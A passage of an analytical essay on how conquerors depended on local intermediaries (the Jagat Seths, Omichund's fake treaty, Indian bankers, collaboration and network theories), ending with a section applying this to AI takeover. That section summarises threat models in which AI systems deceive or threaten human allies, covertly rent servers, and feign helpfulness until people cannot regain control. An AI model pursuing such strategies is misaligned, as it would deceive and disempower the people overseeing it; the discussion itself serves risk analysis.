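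The plotters expected most of the promised money to come from the treasury of the man they were overthrowing, so nobody had to find 17.7 million rupees in advance. But Clive had never met Mir Jafar, and the general's promise of treasure he did not yet control was poor security. The support of the richest bankers in India made the promise easier to believe. After the battle, the treasury held far less than the plotters had hoped. At a meeting in the Seths' house, the parties agreed that Mir Jafar would pay half at once and the rest over three years.

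### Omichund and the two treaties

Omichund was a Sikh merchant who bought goods for the Company in Calcutta and Patna, and he had close ties to the Seths. According to Ghulam Husain Khan, the Seths used him to urge the British to break with Siraj. He also worked with William Watts, the Company's representative at Murshidabad. The historian Sushil Chaudhury cites Omichund's help as one reason the British were better than the French at buying support at court.

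By May 1757 Omichund knew enough to get everyone involved in the plot killed. He wanted 5% of the nawab's treasure, and the British understood that he would expose them if they refused. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a genuine one on white paper that left Omichund out and a false one on red paper that promised him two or three million rupees, depending on the account. Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the royal warships, would not sign the red treaty, so Clive had another man write Watson's name on it. Omichund saw the red treaty and did not reveal the plot.

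A few days after Plassey, at the same meeting about the treasury, Clive had an interpreter tell Omichund that the red paper was a trick and that he would get nothing. Robert Orme, the Company's historian, wrote that Omichund fainted and never recovered his reason. This is doubtful, because Clive told the Company's directors that August that Omichund could still be of use to them. Clive later defended the fraud to a parliamentary committee, saying he "would do it again a hundred times".

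Omichund's mistake was to accept later payment for his silence, which was worth millions to the British on 22 June but nothing by the 24th. No court would enforce a bribe for treason, and he had no soldiers to collect it by force. He could have asked for cash in advance, or for the Seths to hold the money, but either would have required the British to pay someone they already distrusted. This was the principal-agent problem in reverse, because the agent could not check on his masters and had no way of knowing there was a second treaty.

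Clive did not treat the Seths this way. They had no reason to threaten to expose him, because the nawab would have killed them first. The Company also expected to keep needing a bank.

### Who started it?

Jean Law, who headed the French trading post near Murshidabad, said the Seths originated the revolution and that the English could never have managed it without them. Dalrymple agrees, writing that Clive was preparing to take his troops back to Madras in March 1757 when the bankers' envoys drew him into a coup they were already planning. The Daily Star (2022) also dates the conspiracy at Murshidabad to before Clive reached Bengal in the winter of 1756–57.

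Chaudhury argued the opposite in a 1998 paper, excerpted in The Daily Star's *The Road to Plassey*: the British planned the coup and drew the courtiers into it. His evidence comes mostly from the Company's own letters, which show that the British were clearly keener than the courtiers. Watts expected the Indian conspirators to stay neutral and wait for the result. On 11 June the Company's committee in Calcutta decided to march at once, fearing that Siraj would discover the plot. On the 19th Clive was at Katwa, a short march from Plassey, with little more than promises from Mir Jafar. Clive wrote that if Mir Jafar failed him, he might hold his position through the rains and seek an alliance with the Marathas, the raja of Birbhum or the chief minister in Delhi.

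These letters show that in June the British meant to depose Siraj even if his own courtiers backed out, so the idea that the bankers merely hired Clive is too simple. The letters are much weaker evidence about who first thought of deposing him. Clive would have written the same anxious letters if the Seths had wanted a new nawab since 1756 and then grown cautious as the danger approached. They had good reason to be cautious, because their houses, families and bank were in Murshidabad, while Clive could retreat to his ships.

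Law's testimony has its own bias. He had competed with the British for friends at the nawab's court and lost, and losing to the richest bankers in India was less embarrassing than losing to Watts. But he knew the court well, and Ghulam Husain Khan, who had no French failure to excuse, also names the Seths among the leading people urging the British on. Most likely the courtiers began looking for a replacement for Siraj on their own, and the British turned their intrigue into a war. The Seths could not have removed him without someone else's army. In these letters, Clive never proposed fighting on without any Indian ally.

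Siraj could perhaps have stopped the plot. Law thought that any other ruler would have arrested Mir Jafar and the Seths, and that the British would then probably not have dared to advance. Siraj suspected it but made peace with Mir Jafar, who swore on the Quran to fight for him.

### Surat and Benares

The Company found bankers elsewhere in India as it expanded. Surat, on the west coast, had been the great port of the Mughal Empire, and the Company had traded there since 1612. CAPASIA's *Understanding “Aunth” (આન્ટ) in the 18th century* describes how its staff gathered information on local money and credit. In 1759 the Company seized the castle, and from then on shared control of the city with the local nawab.

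The historian Lakshmi Subramanian believes that bankers made this expansion possible. Many of Surat's bankers and brokers were Banias, a group of Hindu and Jain trading castes. Subramanian describes an "Anglo-Bania order" in which they supplied credit and hundis in return for the Company's protection of their property as Mughal authority broke down. She also uses this alliance to explain a riot in August 1795 in which poor Muslims attacked Banias. The Company became less friendly to the bankers once it was secure. Subramanian notes in *Banias and the British* that by the early nineteenth century British officials were preoccupied with how to "clip the wings" of the bankers.

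Michelguglielmo Torri, who has also studied Surat and the riot, rejects this. In *The Eighteenth-Century Social Order in Surat*, a reply to his criticisms, Subramanian says Torri denies that a distinct Bania community existed and takes the word to mean brokers of any religion. If Torri is right, the British had no such group to ally with. *On Colonialism and the Indian Economy* cites him for the view that the order in Surat was coercive, because the British had the upper hand on land and at sea.

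It is hard to decide between the two views from loan records alone, since a willing banker and a frightened one may lend the same amount. The terms of the loans are more useful, because a banker who lends freely can ask for a market rate or refuse, and he may compete for the business. There is evidence of such competition further north in Benares, where two firms, Mannu Lal and Beniparshad, asked the Company to promise them preference in supplying cash to its army. But we can infer little from this about Surat forty years earlier, when the Company had just taken the castle by force.

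The biggest banking firms of the late eighteenth century were in Benares and Patna. Gopaldas-Manohardas and other firms made large loans to the Company's army and cashed its bills as far away as Bombay and Mysore. Their agents travelled with the troops and supplied coin to the paymasters. The Company's debt in India more than tripled between 1798 and 1806, and much of the borrowed money went into the army, which grew from 115,000 to 155,000 men within a few years. In 1803 this army defeated the Marathas and took Delhi. Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, who fought in that war, remarked that no Maratha, from the chief minister to the lowest horseman, "has a shilling".

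### Did bankers bring down the Mughals?

In 1979 the historian Karen Leonard proposed what became known as the "great firm" theory of Mughal decline. She argued that the big banking firms were indispensable to the Mughal state, that they moved their money and trade to regional rulers and the East India Company between about 1650 and 1750, and that this bankrupted the empire.

In *Mughal State Finance and the Premodern World Economy*, John F. Richards (1981) doubted both halves of the argument. He pointed out that the emperors had large cash reserves of their own. Akbar left 70 million rupees in coin when he died in 1605. Richards also re-examined the coup of 1712, in which the future emperor Farrukhsiyar raised an army at Patna. Richards found that most of the money came from captured Bengal tribute worth over ten million rupees, whereas an older history had said that bankers lent it. The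 city's traders were forced to give goods worth at most 300,000 rupees, about 3% as much.

Leonard (1981), in *Indigenous Banking Firms in Mughal India*, answered that the firms had provided working capital for campaigns, trade and construction, run the hundi system, and regulated the exchange of coins. A state could hold a great deal of silver and still need bankers to move it. This is a fair reply to the point about treasure, but it does not show that the bankers withdrew their services, or that the empire fell because they did.

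Sheth (2023), in *Bankrolling Empire*, tests the theory on one family, the Jhaveris of Ahmedabad in western India, who served the Mughals as jewellers and bankers. Sheth concludes that Richards was right about the seventeenth century, when emperors borrowed mainly in emergencies and the Jhaveris could not dictate terms, and that Leonard was right about the later states, which relied on private lenders. Between the two periods, the Mughals ran out of money, largely because of long wars in the south. The bankers became important because the empire declined, so they can hardly have been the first cause of its decline.

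The Jhaveris' wealth also gave them little protection, and a ruler could take their money whether or not they chose to support him. In October 1726 the Mughal governor Sarbuland Khan, who already owed Khushalchand Jhaveri several hundred thousand rupees, asked for more. When Khushalchand hesitated, the governor whipped him in front of the city's leading merchants, had his house dug up for treasure, and three days later flogged him until he paid another 200,000 rupees.

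### Lending to the winner

In the strongest version of this claim about the Company, Dalrymple writes that financiers across India decided to back it rather than the Marathas or the sultans of Mysore, and that this above all established British rule. According to the historian Rajat Kanta Ray, whom he quotes, the Company appealed to financiers because it had a reputation for paying its debts and the largest revenue surplus in the country to offer as security.

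That surplus came from conquest. Before Plassey, the Company borrowed from the Seths to buy cloth and saltpetre. After the emperor granted it the right to Bengal's taxes in 1765, it could borrow against the province's income. By the end of the century Bengal yielded a surplus of 25 million rupees a year, while Mahadji Scindia, one of the main Maratha leaders, struggled to get 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa. If each had borrowed a million rupees at 10%, a year's interest would have taken 0.4% of the Company's surplus and about 8% of Scindia's receipts from Malwa. The comparison is rough, since Scindia had other lands, but bankers had a financial reason to prefer lending to the Company, whether or not they liked the British.

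Bankers helped bring about the conquest of Bengal when the Company was still a risky client and the Seths had a personal enemy to remove. After 1765, bankers lent to the Company largely because it was already powerful, and their loans made it more so. The Company lost a battle near Pune in 1779 and a division of 3,800 men at Pollilur, in the south, the next year. With Bengal's taxes and the bankers' advances, it could withstand such defeats and raise new troops, while Scindia was less able to recover from mistakes.

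The bankers also probably never decided anything together. If one Benares house had refused to lend, the Company could have borrowed from another that wanted its business. To stop the Company, many competing firms would have had to refuse at once, and each would have lost money by refusing.

### What became of the Seths

The Company's demands for payment left Mir Jafar short of money from the start. In 1757 Luke Scrafton, a Company official, wrote to Clive that the new nawab could pay only by "fleecing" the Seths, whose riches would make "a very convenient crime".

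Mir Jafar's son-in-law, Mir Qasim, replaced him in 1760 and soon fell out with the British. He considered the Seths British agents and complained that for three years they had ignored his summonses, stopped doing business and tried to throw his government into confusion. In 1763 he arrested Mahtab Rai and Swaroop Chand, took much of their wealth and had them killed. The Company had protested at the arrest, but its troops did not reach the two men in time, and the family's own guards were no help.

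Clive made their sons the government's bankers in 1765, but the bank never recovered. Indian nobles and the British both pressed it for loans, and it could not collect what it had lent to Mir Jafar, Mir Qasim or the Company, which let its debts to the family mount up. Evidently the Company, despite its good name as a borrower, did not feel bound to pay a creditor it no longer needed. The Seths lost their position as the government's bankers when the capital moved to Calcutta in 1772, and ten years later the Company formally gave it to the house of Gopaldas.

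Subramanian, interviewed by The Week, thinks the Seths expected the British to intervene and then leave, as the Marathas had. They had changed nawabs before without losing the mint or the revenue business. But the earlier nawabs were not merchants and had needed a banker to run both, whereas the Company was a trading firm with its own accountants and wanted Bengal's commerce for itself. Later generations of the family applied to the British government of India for stipends, citing their ancestors' help to the British.

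## Whether intermediaries were necessary, and how conquerors came to need them less

The Jagat Seths helped the East India Company take power in Bengal in 1757, and fifteen years later the Company could manage without them. It may have needed them badly at first and then outgrown them, or it may have needed somebody with money but never that particular family. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about how far conquest depended on local help. They usually count chiefs, kings, clerks and soldiers as helpers, as well as intermediaries such as interpreters, informants, defectors and financiers, so their conclusions do not always hold for intermediaries alone.

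### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1953 the British historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that Britain's empire extended well beyond the territories it ruled, to countries where it had influence without sovereignty. They called this informal empire. Robinson added the idea of collaboration in a 1972 essay. According to Attard's *Informal Empire* (2022), collaboration made both formal and informal empire workable.

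Robinson used "collaboration" to mean the local cooperation that an imperial power needed to gain and keep control. He wanted to know how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed whole societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small groups of nationalists had later persuaded the Europeans to leave. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues in *Cooperation and Empire*, his answer was that local people helped to create the empires, then to preserve them, and eventually to dissolve them.

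Reinhard's argument in *Agency, Cooperation, and Oligarchy* (2020) begins with how little money and how few people Europeans could spare for any one colony. Most colonies lost money, so governments ran them as cheaply as they could. He gives figures from the height of British rule. Around 1940, 386 white officials governed 20 million Nigerians, about one for every 52,000 people. The Indian Civil Service, which ran a country of hundreds of millions, had 1,142 members in 1909.

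Robinson inferred that so few outsiders could rule only if many local people cooperated. The small number of outsiders does not prove this alone, since a small force can frighten a large population. Suppose a governor has enough soldiers to punish any five of 500 villages. He can burn the first village that refuses to pay its taxes, but he cannot collect from all 500 if they refuse together. He therefore needs most villages, or the chiefs who answer for them, to pay without soldiers being sent. Reinhard argues that a few officials were enough partly because everyone knew they could call in troops, and because steamships and the telegraph had cut communication times from years to days or weeks.

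Imperial rulers who needed local people's cooperation had to accept some of their terms, and those terms shaped the empire. In the late eighteenth century the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in south India, would cooperate with the British only if they supplied troops against his Indian rivals. Bührer and colleagues trace Britain's later system of "subsidiary alliances" with Indian princes to this demand, rather than to any plan from London or Calcutta. Local conditions also shaped taxation. In India the British could take over the Mughal revenue system and its staff, but most of sub-Saharan Africa had no such bureaucracy, so they had to introduce rural taxation there.

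If empires rested on cooperation, they were in danger when people withdrew it. A government that had never had enough officials or soldiers to rule by itself could not suddenly find them when local leaders stopped helping. Bührer and colleagues add that colonial governments partly caused this problem themselves in the late nineteenth century, when they replaced chiefs with bureaucrats and lost touch with their subjects.

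### MacDonald on who knew whom

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald asked the narrower question of why some conquests were easy while others ended in ruin. He points to social ties, which people form through repeated trade, political dealings and other contact. He argues that conquest is easiest where local elites have many ties to the outsider and few to one another, and hardest where the reverse is true. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) contains three reviews of the book and MacDonald's reply.

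Elites who seldom deal with one another find it hard to agree on a common cause or share the burden of resistance. An outside power that has dealt with local elites for years can tell reliable helpers from opportunists, and local people who have seen it keep its bargains are more likely to believe its promises. MacDonald therefore thinks a conqueror cannot simply buy good collaborators when the invasion begins.

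He tested this on British campaigns in India (1798–1805), southern Africa (1842–54) and Nigeria (1884–97), and on the American occupation of Iraq after 2003. He also made comparisons among three Indian states and among several African chiefdoms, so his cases included British failures as well as successes. He concluded that ties formed before the conquest mattered more than any other single factor, including weapons. European armies in Africa and Asia often fought without their best regiments or equipment, far from home, against people who knew the terrain.

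Peter Liberman, a reviewer, found MacDonald convincing on the value of collaborators and of divided opponents, but less convincing on why ties should have these effects. When the ruler of Awadh, in north India, died in 1797, his relatives presumably knew one another well, yet they competed for British help to win the throne. In the Niger Delta, the British had few earlier ties and still overcame a divided population. In both places, rivalry among local people seems to have mattered more than existing ties. Liberman also doubted that local elites could learn much from past dealings about how foreigners would behave once they had military control. The Seths, who had dealt with the Company for decades, may be an example.

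MacDonald also asks about cost, so his answer is better evidence that intermediaries helped than that a rich and patient invader would have failed without them.

### Influence without office

Robinson wrote mostly about elites, and MacDonald about ties to elites. Grynaviski explains how a person without high rank could matter as much. Someone may be central to a network because he knows many people, as a president does, or because two groups can reach each other only through him, even if he knows few people in either. Grynaviski calls the second kind of influence the "power of betweenness". Henry Kissinger had some of it, along with high office, when he controlled communications between the White House and the Kremlin through private talks with the Soviet ambassador. A trader or missionary with no office can use it to start or prevent a war by changing what each side hears.

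Network researchers measure how much a person serves as an intermediary with a score called betweenness. For every pair of other people, they find the shortest chains of acquaintances connecting the two and calculate the share that runs through that person. The person's betweenness is the sum of these shares. Suppose five Spaniards all know one another, five Mexica all know one another, and one interpreter knows all ten. The shortest chain between any Spaniard and any Mexica runs through the interpreter, and there are 25 such pairs, so the interpreter's betweenness is 25. If a second interpreter arrives with the same ties, each pair has two equally short chains, and the first interpreter's score falls to 12.5.

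The first interpreter has lost half her influence, although she is as skilled as before and knows the same people. Influence also depended on the alternatives in Grynaviski's Samoan case. Harald Marsh Sewall, the American consul in Samoa in 1887, linked its king to much of the state. Grynaviski writes that without Sewall, the link would have been long and indirect, and would probably have gone through Germany. Sewall had influence because this other route was so much worse.

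### Victories without helpers, and defeats with them

Robinson set out to explain empires that existed, which makes it easy to overrate whatever they had in common. Suppose historians found intermediaries in all of twenty successful invasions. That would be weak evidence that invaders needed them if twenty failed invasions had intermediaries too. An outsider could gain a well-placed defector and still get nothing lasting from him, as the Song did with Li Tan in 1262.

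The reviews of MacDonald's book supply several cases for a fairer comparison:

| Outsider and target | Ties to local people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in the American Revolution | Many, in Canada, the southern colonies and the western Indian nations | Defeat |
| Britain in the Opium Wars with China | Few | Victory |
| Britain in the Niger Delta | Few, but the population was divided | Victory |
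| United States in Iraq from 2003 | Few | Quick military victory, then failure to keep order |
| United States in Anbar, western Iraq, from September 2006 | New ties to Sunni tribal leaders, whom it paid | Violence fell |

The American Revolution shows that local help was not enough to win, but only a victory without such help could show that it was unnecessary. The Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60 come closest to that. Michael Neiberg, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, credits the British victories largely to better technology and organisation, although the Qing dynasty's internal troubles also contributed.

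But Britain wanted less from China than from India. According to Reinhard, the first war began after the Chinese authorities burned British merchants' opium and the merchants demanded £22 million in compensation from a government that did not have the money. Britain gained an open market and Hong Kong. It did not need to find out who owned each field in Guangdong or collect taxes from the farmers, so it could win with gunboats and a treaty.

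Iraq shows the same difference between winning and ruling. Social ties played no part in the defeat of Saddam Hussein's army. Afterwards the Americans disbanded that army, barred former members of the ruling party from government jobs, and relied for intelligence on exiles who were out of touch with the country. They began to do better in Anbar once they found local partners, though civil war returned in 2014. The United States also sent more troops in 2007, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the partners.

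How much outsiders needed intermediaries depended on what they wanted from the people they conquered. Settlers who wanted land could drive its inhabitants away, but a government that lived on peasants' taxes needed the peasants to stay and someone to collect the taxes. Reinhard limits the problem of cooperation to colonies where a few Europeans ruled a large native population. He leaves out fortified trading posts and settlement colonies, which he regards as under exclusive European control.

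Weapons and disease also limit how much intermediaries can explain. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan before Cortés returned to besiege it. Liberman points out that nearly half of all conquests in Africa, Asia and similar regions since 1815 happened in the 1880s and 1890s, when Western armies had new rifles that were slow to reach their opponents. He finds it hard to imagine a change in social ties that could have caused so many conquests at once. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896, but its emperor, Menelik II, had collected an unusually large stock of modern rifles. MacDonald objects that a theory based on superior weapons predicts success everywhere and cannot explain why some campaigns went so much worse than others. The two arguments are compatible, since rifles may explain why so many conquests came in those two decades, and local ties may explain why some went worse than others.

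### What counts as collaboration

Critics of Robinson and Gallagher complained that they used the word "empire" too broadly, to cover almost any kind of influence. "Collaboration" can be used too broadly as well. If a king who signs a treaty, a clerk who copies it and a porter who carries the baggage at gunpoint are all collaborators, then every conquest must have had collaborators. Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis "may have been a truism" to some extent, but reply that most historians before him had largely ignored local people's part in empire.

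Bührer and colleagues also dislike the word "collaboration". For German and French readers it recalls people who worked for the Nazi occupiers, and in former colonies it can mean a traitor to the nation. They prefer "cooperation" for most cases and keep "collaboration" for people who served the outsiders willingly while knowing that they would damage or destroy the existing order. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, the chronicler who named the Seths among the plotters against Siraj-ud-Daulah. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he thought their misgovernment was draining Bengal's wealth. Bührer and colleagues do not think even "forced cooperation" adequately describes slavery, so their terms would leave out Malintzin, at least in her first months with Cortés.

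Asking which services an outsider could get by threats alone helps keep the theory from becoming empty. A soldier can see whether a porter is carrying his load, but not whether an interpreter has softened an insult or an informant has left out an important name. Conquerors did force people to interpret, but could not easily make them do it well. The claim that outsiders needed willing help is therefore strongest for work they could not check.

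A rival school starts from force. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) treats imperialism as a response to differences in power, in which somebody will try to exploit any gap and supply the reasons later. The historian D. A. Washbrook describes British rule in nineteenth-century India as a "military offensive against civil society" (discussed in *The Oxford History of the British Empire*, London Review of Books). The army spread its garrisons across the country, and soldiers attended revenue collection. MacDonald himself later assembled data on 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 to study why colonial powers harmed civilians (MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*).

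This is a good reason not to picture empire as a series of bargains, but it weakens Robinson's theory less than it seems to. Soldiers can make a farmer pay his taxes, but they still need somebody to tell them what he owes. Bührer and colleagues call coercion and cooperation "two sides of the same coin", because a colonial state that failed to get cooperation usually tried to enforce it. Local partners also sometimes signed documents under duress, which Europeans then filed as proof of consent to make their conquests look legitimate.

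### Would somebody else have stepped forward?

An outsider that needed an interpreter or a banker might still have managed with a different one. MacDonald's theory implies that good substitutes were scarce, because trust took years to build. Adria Lawrence, the third reviewer, thinks his chapters on South Africa and Nigeria suggest otherwise, since the British formed useful alliances there during the conquests. She adds that an invasion can destroy old trust. Moroccan leaders who had worked with the French came to distrust them as it became clear that France wanted to take over the country.

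An outsider could also create more potential helpers by deepening local divisions. In 1904 a Moroccan bandit named Raisuni kidnapped a group of Europeans and demanded control of Tangier. The sultan warned that giving in would break up his territory, but the French insisted that he do so. The sultan's rivals grew stronger, and France later argued that Morocco had become ungovernable and needed a protector.

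Lawrence notes that the people with the most reason to help an outsider were those on the margins of their own society, who often had the least to offer. A ruler's penniless cousin might volunteer in any year, but he could not bring over an army as Lü Wenhuan's relatives did, or lend money as the Seths did. Conquerors could usually have found someone else for ordinary translation, guiding and clerical work, but it was much harder to replace an interpreter at first contact or a general whose old colleagues would follow him.

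Reinhard thinks that Cortés might have taken a city or two without his Indigenous troops, but no more. Nobody can make a similar claim about a single intermediary with the same confidence. The evidence from all these cases suggests that outsiders who wanted to rule a large population and live off its taxes needed intermediaries of some kind, at least at first, but could seldom have said in advance which of them would be irreplaceable.

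### Learning to do without them

An intermediary's bargaining power depends on the outsider's next-best choice. Suppose a banker's loan is worth 100,000 rupees to a company, and the best loan it could get elsewhere is worth 20,000. The banker can hold out for terms that cost the company up to 80,000 rupees more than the other lender's. If a rival appears whose loan is worth 95,000, he can hold out for at most 5,000 more than the rival's terms, even though his own loan is worth the same as before. Conquerors who expect to stay for years have a strong reason to look for such rivals or train their own people.

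The Company reduced its need for interpreters by teaching its officials Indian languages. In 1800 Richard Wellesley, its governor-general and Arthur Wellesley's elder brother, founded Fort William College in Calcutta. Many new officials arrived from Britain in their teens, knowing no Indian language, and had to rely on munshis and interpreters. At the college they studied Persian, Hindustani, Bengali and other languages before taking up their posts. John Gilchrist, a Scottish surgeon turned linguist, taught Hindustani, and the missionary William Carey taught Bengali. Both depended on Indian scholars, who taught many of the classes and wrote much of the prose that the students read, so the Company first had to hire more people who could have worked as interpreters.

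Even an official who could follow only half of a hearing might notice that a witness had talked for three minutes and the interpreter for ten seconds. In the example of the five Spaniards and five Mexica, the interpreter's score falls from 25 to 10 if one Spaniard learns Nahuatl and gets to know all the Mexica, because he can talk to them directly and carry messages for his companions. In 1837 the Company began to drop Persian as the language of government, which made a munshi's mastery of it less valuable. The British still missed a great deal, as the rebellion of 1857 showed, because a college that taught officials grammar could not teach them who was related to whom.

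The Company also came to depend less on intermediaries for revenue. After 1765 it left the collection of Bengal's taxes to an Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, who knew the system when its own officials did not. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the new governor, had him arrested on orders from London, put the Company in charge of the collection and moved the treasury from Murshidabad to Calcutta. British officials believed that the zamindars were cheating the government and oppressing the peasants, and in the 1790s Governor-General Cornwallis tried to turn them into landlords on the English model. Each zamindar now owed a fixed sum by a fixed date, and the government could auction his land if he did not pay. He kept his income but had much less to bargain with. Cornwallis also closed the senior posts in the administration to Indians.

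In Hyderabad the Company reversed its relationship with the Nizam by supplying him with soldiers. Its first envoys had to follow the etiquette of his court, where people regarded them as possible clients or, at best, useful auxiliaries. But the more the Nizam relied on British troops, the harder it became to send them away, and the British used this dependence to control him. Reinhard says the Nizam, like the lords of Tlaxcala, had believed the Europeans were his junior partners.

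James Achilles Kirkpatrick, the Company's British representative in Hyderabad, secured the decisive treaties of 1798 and 1800. He lived like the local nobility, married into it and converted to Islam. The Company no longer needed a Hyderabadi to explain the court to it, but now it could not check its own envoy's loyalties. Richard Wellesley ordered an investigation that nearly ended Kirkpatrick's career.

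Outsiders could replace an individual intermediary more easily than they could do without one. In 1921 the British made Faisal, a prince from Mecca who had never been to Iraq, the country's first king. They expected him to depend on them because he had no following there. But he soon learned to use his position between the British and the Iraqis to gain power for himself, as Grynaviski's account of betweenness would suggest.

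Not every conqueror tried to replace the people it had first relied on. In Peru the Spanish crown governed through local chiefs called *curacas*. When Spanish settlers offered the crown 7.6 million pesos in 1555 to make their encomiendas hereditary, an assembly of curacas offered 7.7 million. The crown avoided a decision. More than twenty years after Cajamarca, the chiefs still had enough money and authority to bid against the conquerors.

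Replacing local intermediaries caused problems where it went furthest. Colonial governments in twentieth-century Africa used "native guards" to police villages and organise forced labour, and often posted them far from home. These men had no relatives or friends in the district to restrain or inform them, were poorly paid, and seldom had the backing of their European superiors. They became notorious for extortion and killings. A local chief would have demanded more from the government, but he would have known the villagers.

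Europeans also continued to need local people in large numbers. Officials counted 21,466 Indians in the lower administration in 1887, and 2.5 million Indians served Britain in the Second World War. Hardly any of them could have demanded what the Seths or the Nizam once had, because the government could replace any one clerk or corporal within a week, though it could not have replaced them all. Reinhard describes decolonisation as a takeover by new elites who had learned how their rulers governed and could finally do it themselves.

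## Whether an AI would need human intermediaries: the argument and the test of language and information

The East India Company learned to do without particular intermediaries, but it always had officials and soldiers of its own. An *AI outsider* (an AI system, or many copies of one, that seeks control the people around it have not granted) would have neither. It might therefore depend on local people even more than Cortés did, or it might depend on them less because it could read and write their languages from the start.

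### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly despite four handicaps. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources and knew very little about the places they invaded. Their technology and cunning were only somewhat better than their opponents'. They also fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

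In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque, the third conqueror in the essay, helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. By 1513 he had carried out the plan, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Local allies were crucial to him, as they were to Cortés.

Afonso matters to the argument because epidemics did not help him. Readers objected that disease, rather than cunning, had defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, and that it also struck his Native allies.

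Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors' cunning came from experience. The Portuguese had been taking African ports for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but he suggested that greater intelligence might make up for that. It would not necessarily need new weapons either. Better software for flying drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda might be enough. He imagined humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, while the advisers become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

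Kokotajlo discusses alliances at length but doesn't mention interpreters or financiers. He credits the conquistadors with shrewd diplomacy "despite not knowing the local culture or history", but Cortés relied on his interpreter Malintzin to talk to the Tlaxcalans. If some of that shrewdness was hers, the essay overstates what a clever outsider can do alone and understates what one can do with a well-placed helper. The omission matters less to his account of AI advisers, who have human partners from the beginning.

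### Karnofsky's 300 million workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people, mainly because there could be so many of them. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

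Each copy could do only what a person can do remotely from a computer, so none could carry a box or guard a door. Humans could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky answered that the AIs would first acquire an "AI headquarters", property where they could run safely. Human allies could rent the servers and own the buildings, and the authorities would see only an ordinary business. The AIs might recruit these allies by deception, by threats, or by honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover.

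These allies are effectively intermediaries, but Karnofsky considered them helpful rather than necessary to the plan. The AIs might instead appear to be working for the company that owned their servers while using the machines for themselves. They might also rent servers by posing as customers, since cloud companies seldom need to meet the people they rent to. Human allies could still affect the timing. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that several groups of AIs might be competing, and that a group with human support might move early to keep a rival from acting first.

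Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic and changed his emphasis by July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He now thought that the best strategy for an AI not yet far beyond human ability would often be to do nothing except be helpful and honest, while people put it in charge of more and more until they could no longer take control back. The Nizam of Hyderabad gave the British a similar advantage by relying on their troops until he could not send them away.

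An AI that followed this strategy would not have to recruit anyone, because its employers would give it access and authority without knowing what it planned to do with them. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that AI companies keep replacing their models, so an AI that waited too long might be replaced by one with different goals, and Karnofsky agreed. Karnofsky also observed that humans would start with most of the resources and would be defending their own ground. He thought AIs could overcome both advantages only with better technology, so he worried most about their ability to do research.

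### Who would keep the power on?

Without people or robots to do the physical work, even 300 million copies of an AI could not replace a burnt-out transformer. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives an early version of the resulting objection. An AI that killed everyone while people still ran the power stations would soon stop running. If it first built robots to take over the work, people might notice and attack before it had enough.

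A scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that human extinction would be hard to bring about. According to The Sociable's summary, an AI would need, among other things, either human help or capable robots to act in the physical world, and a way to survive without human maintainers.

This objection is strong against the claim that an AI could soon exterminate people and carry on without them, but much weaker against the claim that an AI could rule them. The East India Company governed Indians for a century even though it could not have survived in India without them. The essay on robotic infrastructure concedes that an AI without robots might dominate the world by enslaving people.

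Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has tried to make it possible to forecast when AI could become independent of humans. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, build power plants, and repair everything as it wore out. In January, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She added that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still needing people for important physical work.

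The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he put the chance of it within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years. Six years earlier he had written that sidewalk delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels, seemed about to be everywhere. They worked, but by the time of the debate they still had not spread that far. He also doubted that robots would soon match the human hand or work for decades, as the human body can, without going back to the factory. Cotra thought robots' main weakness was their control software, which AI companies are good at improving.

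They disagreed less about what would come first. Both could imagine a period in which an AI made the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces did what it told them. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hoped people would not put up with it.

Kokotajlo now also gives human labour a larger role. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, put to him a version of the objection, that a superintelligence might design a perfect robot plumber, but people would still own the land for the factory and run the supply chains. Douthat guessed that getting from the design to large numbers of factories would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo expected it to go much faster, because governments afraid of falling behind China would supply money, materials and workers and suspend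 the rules.

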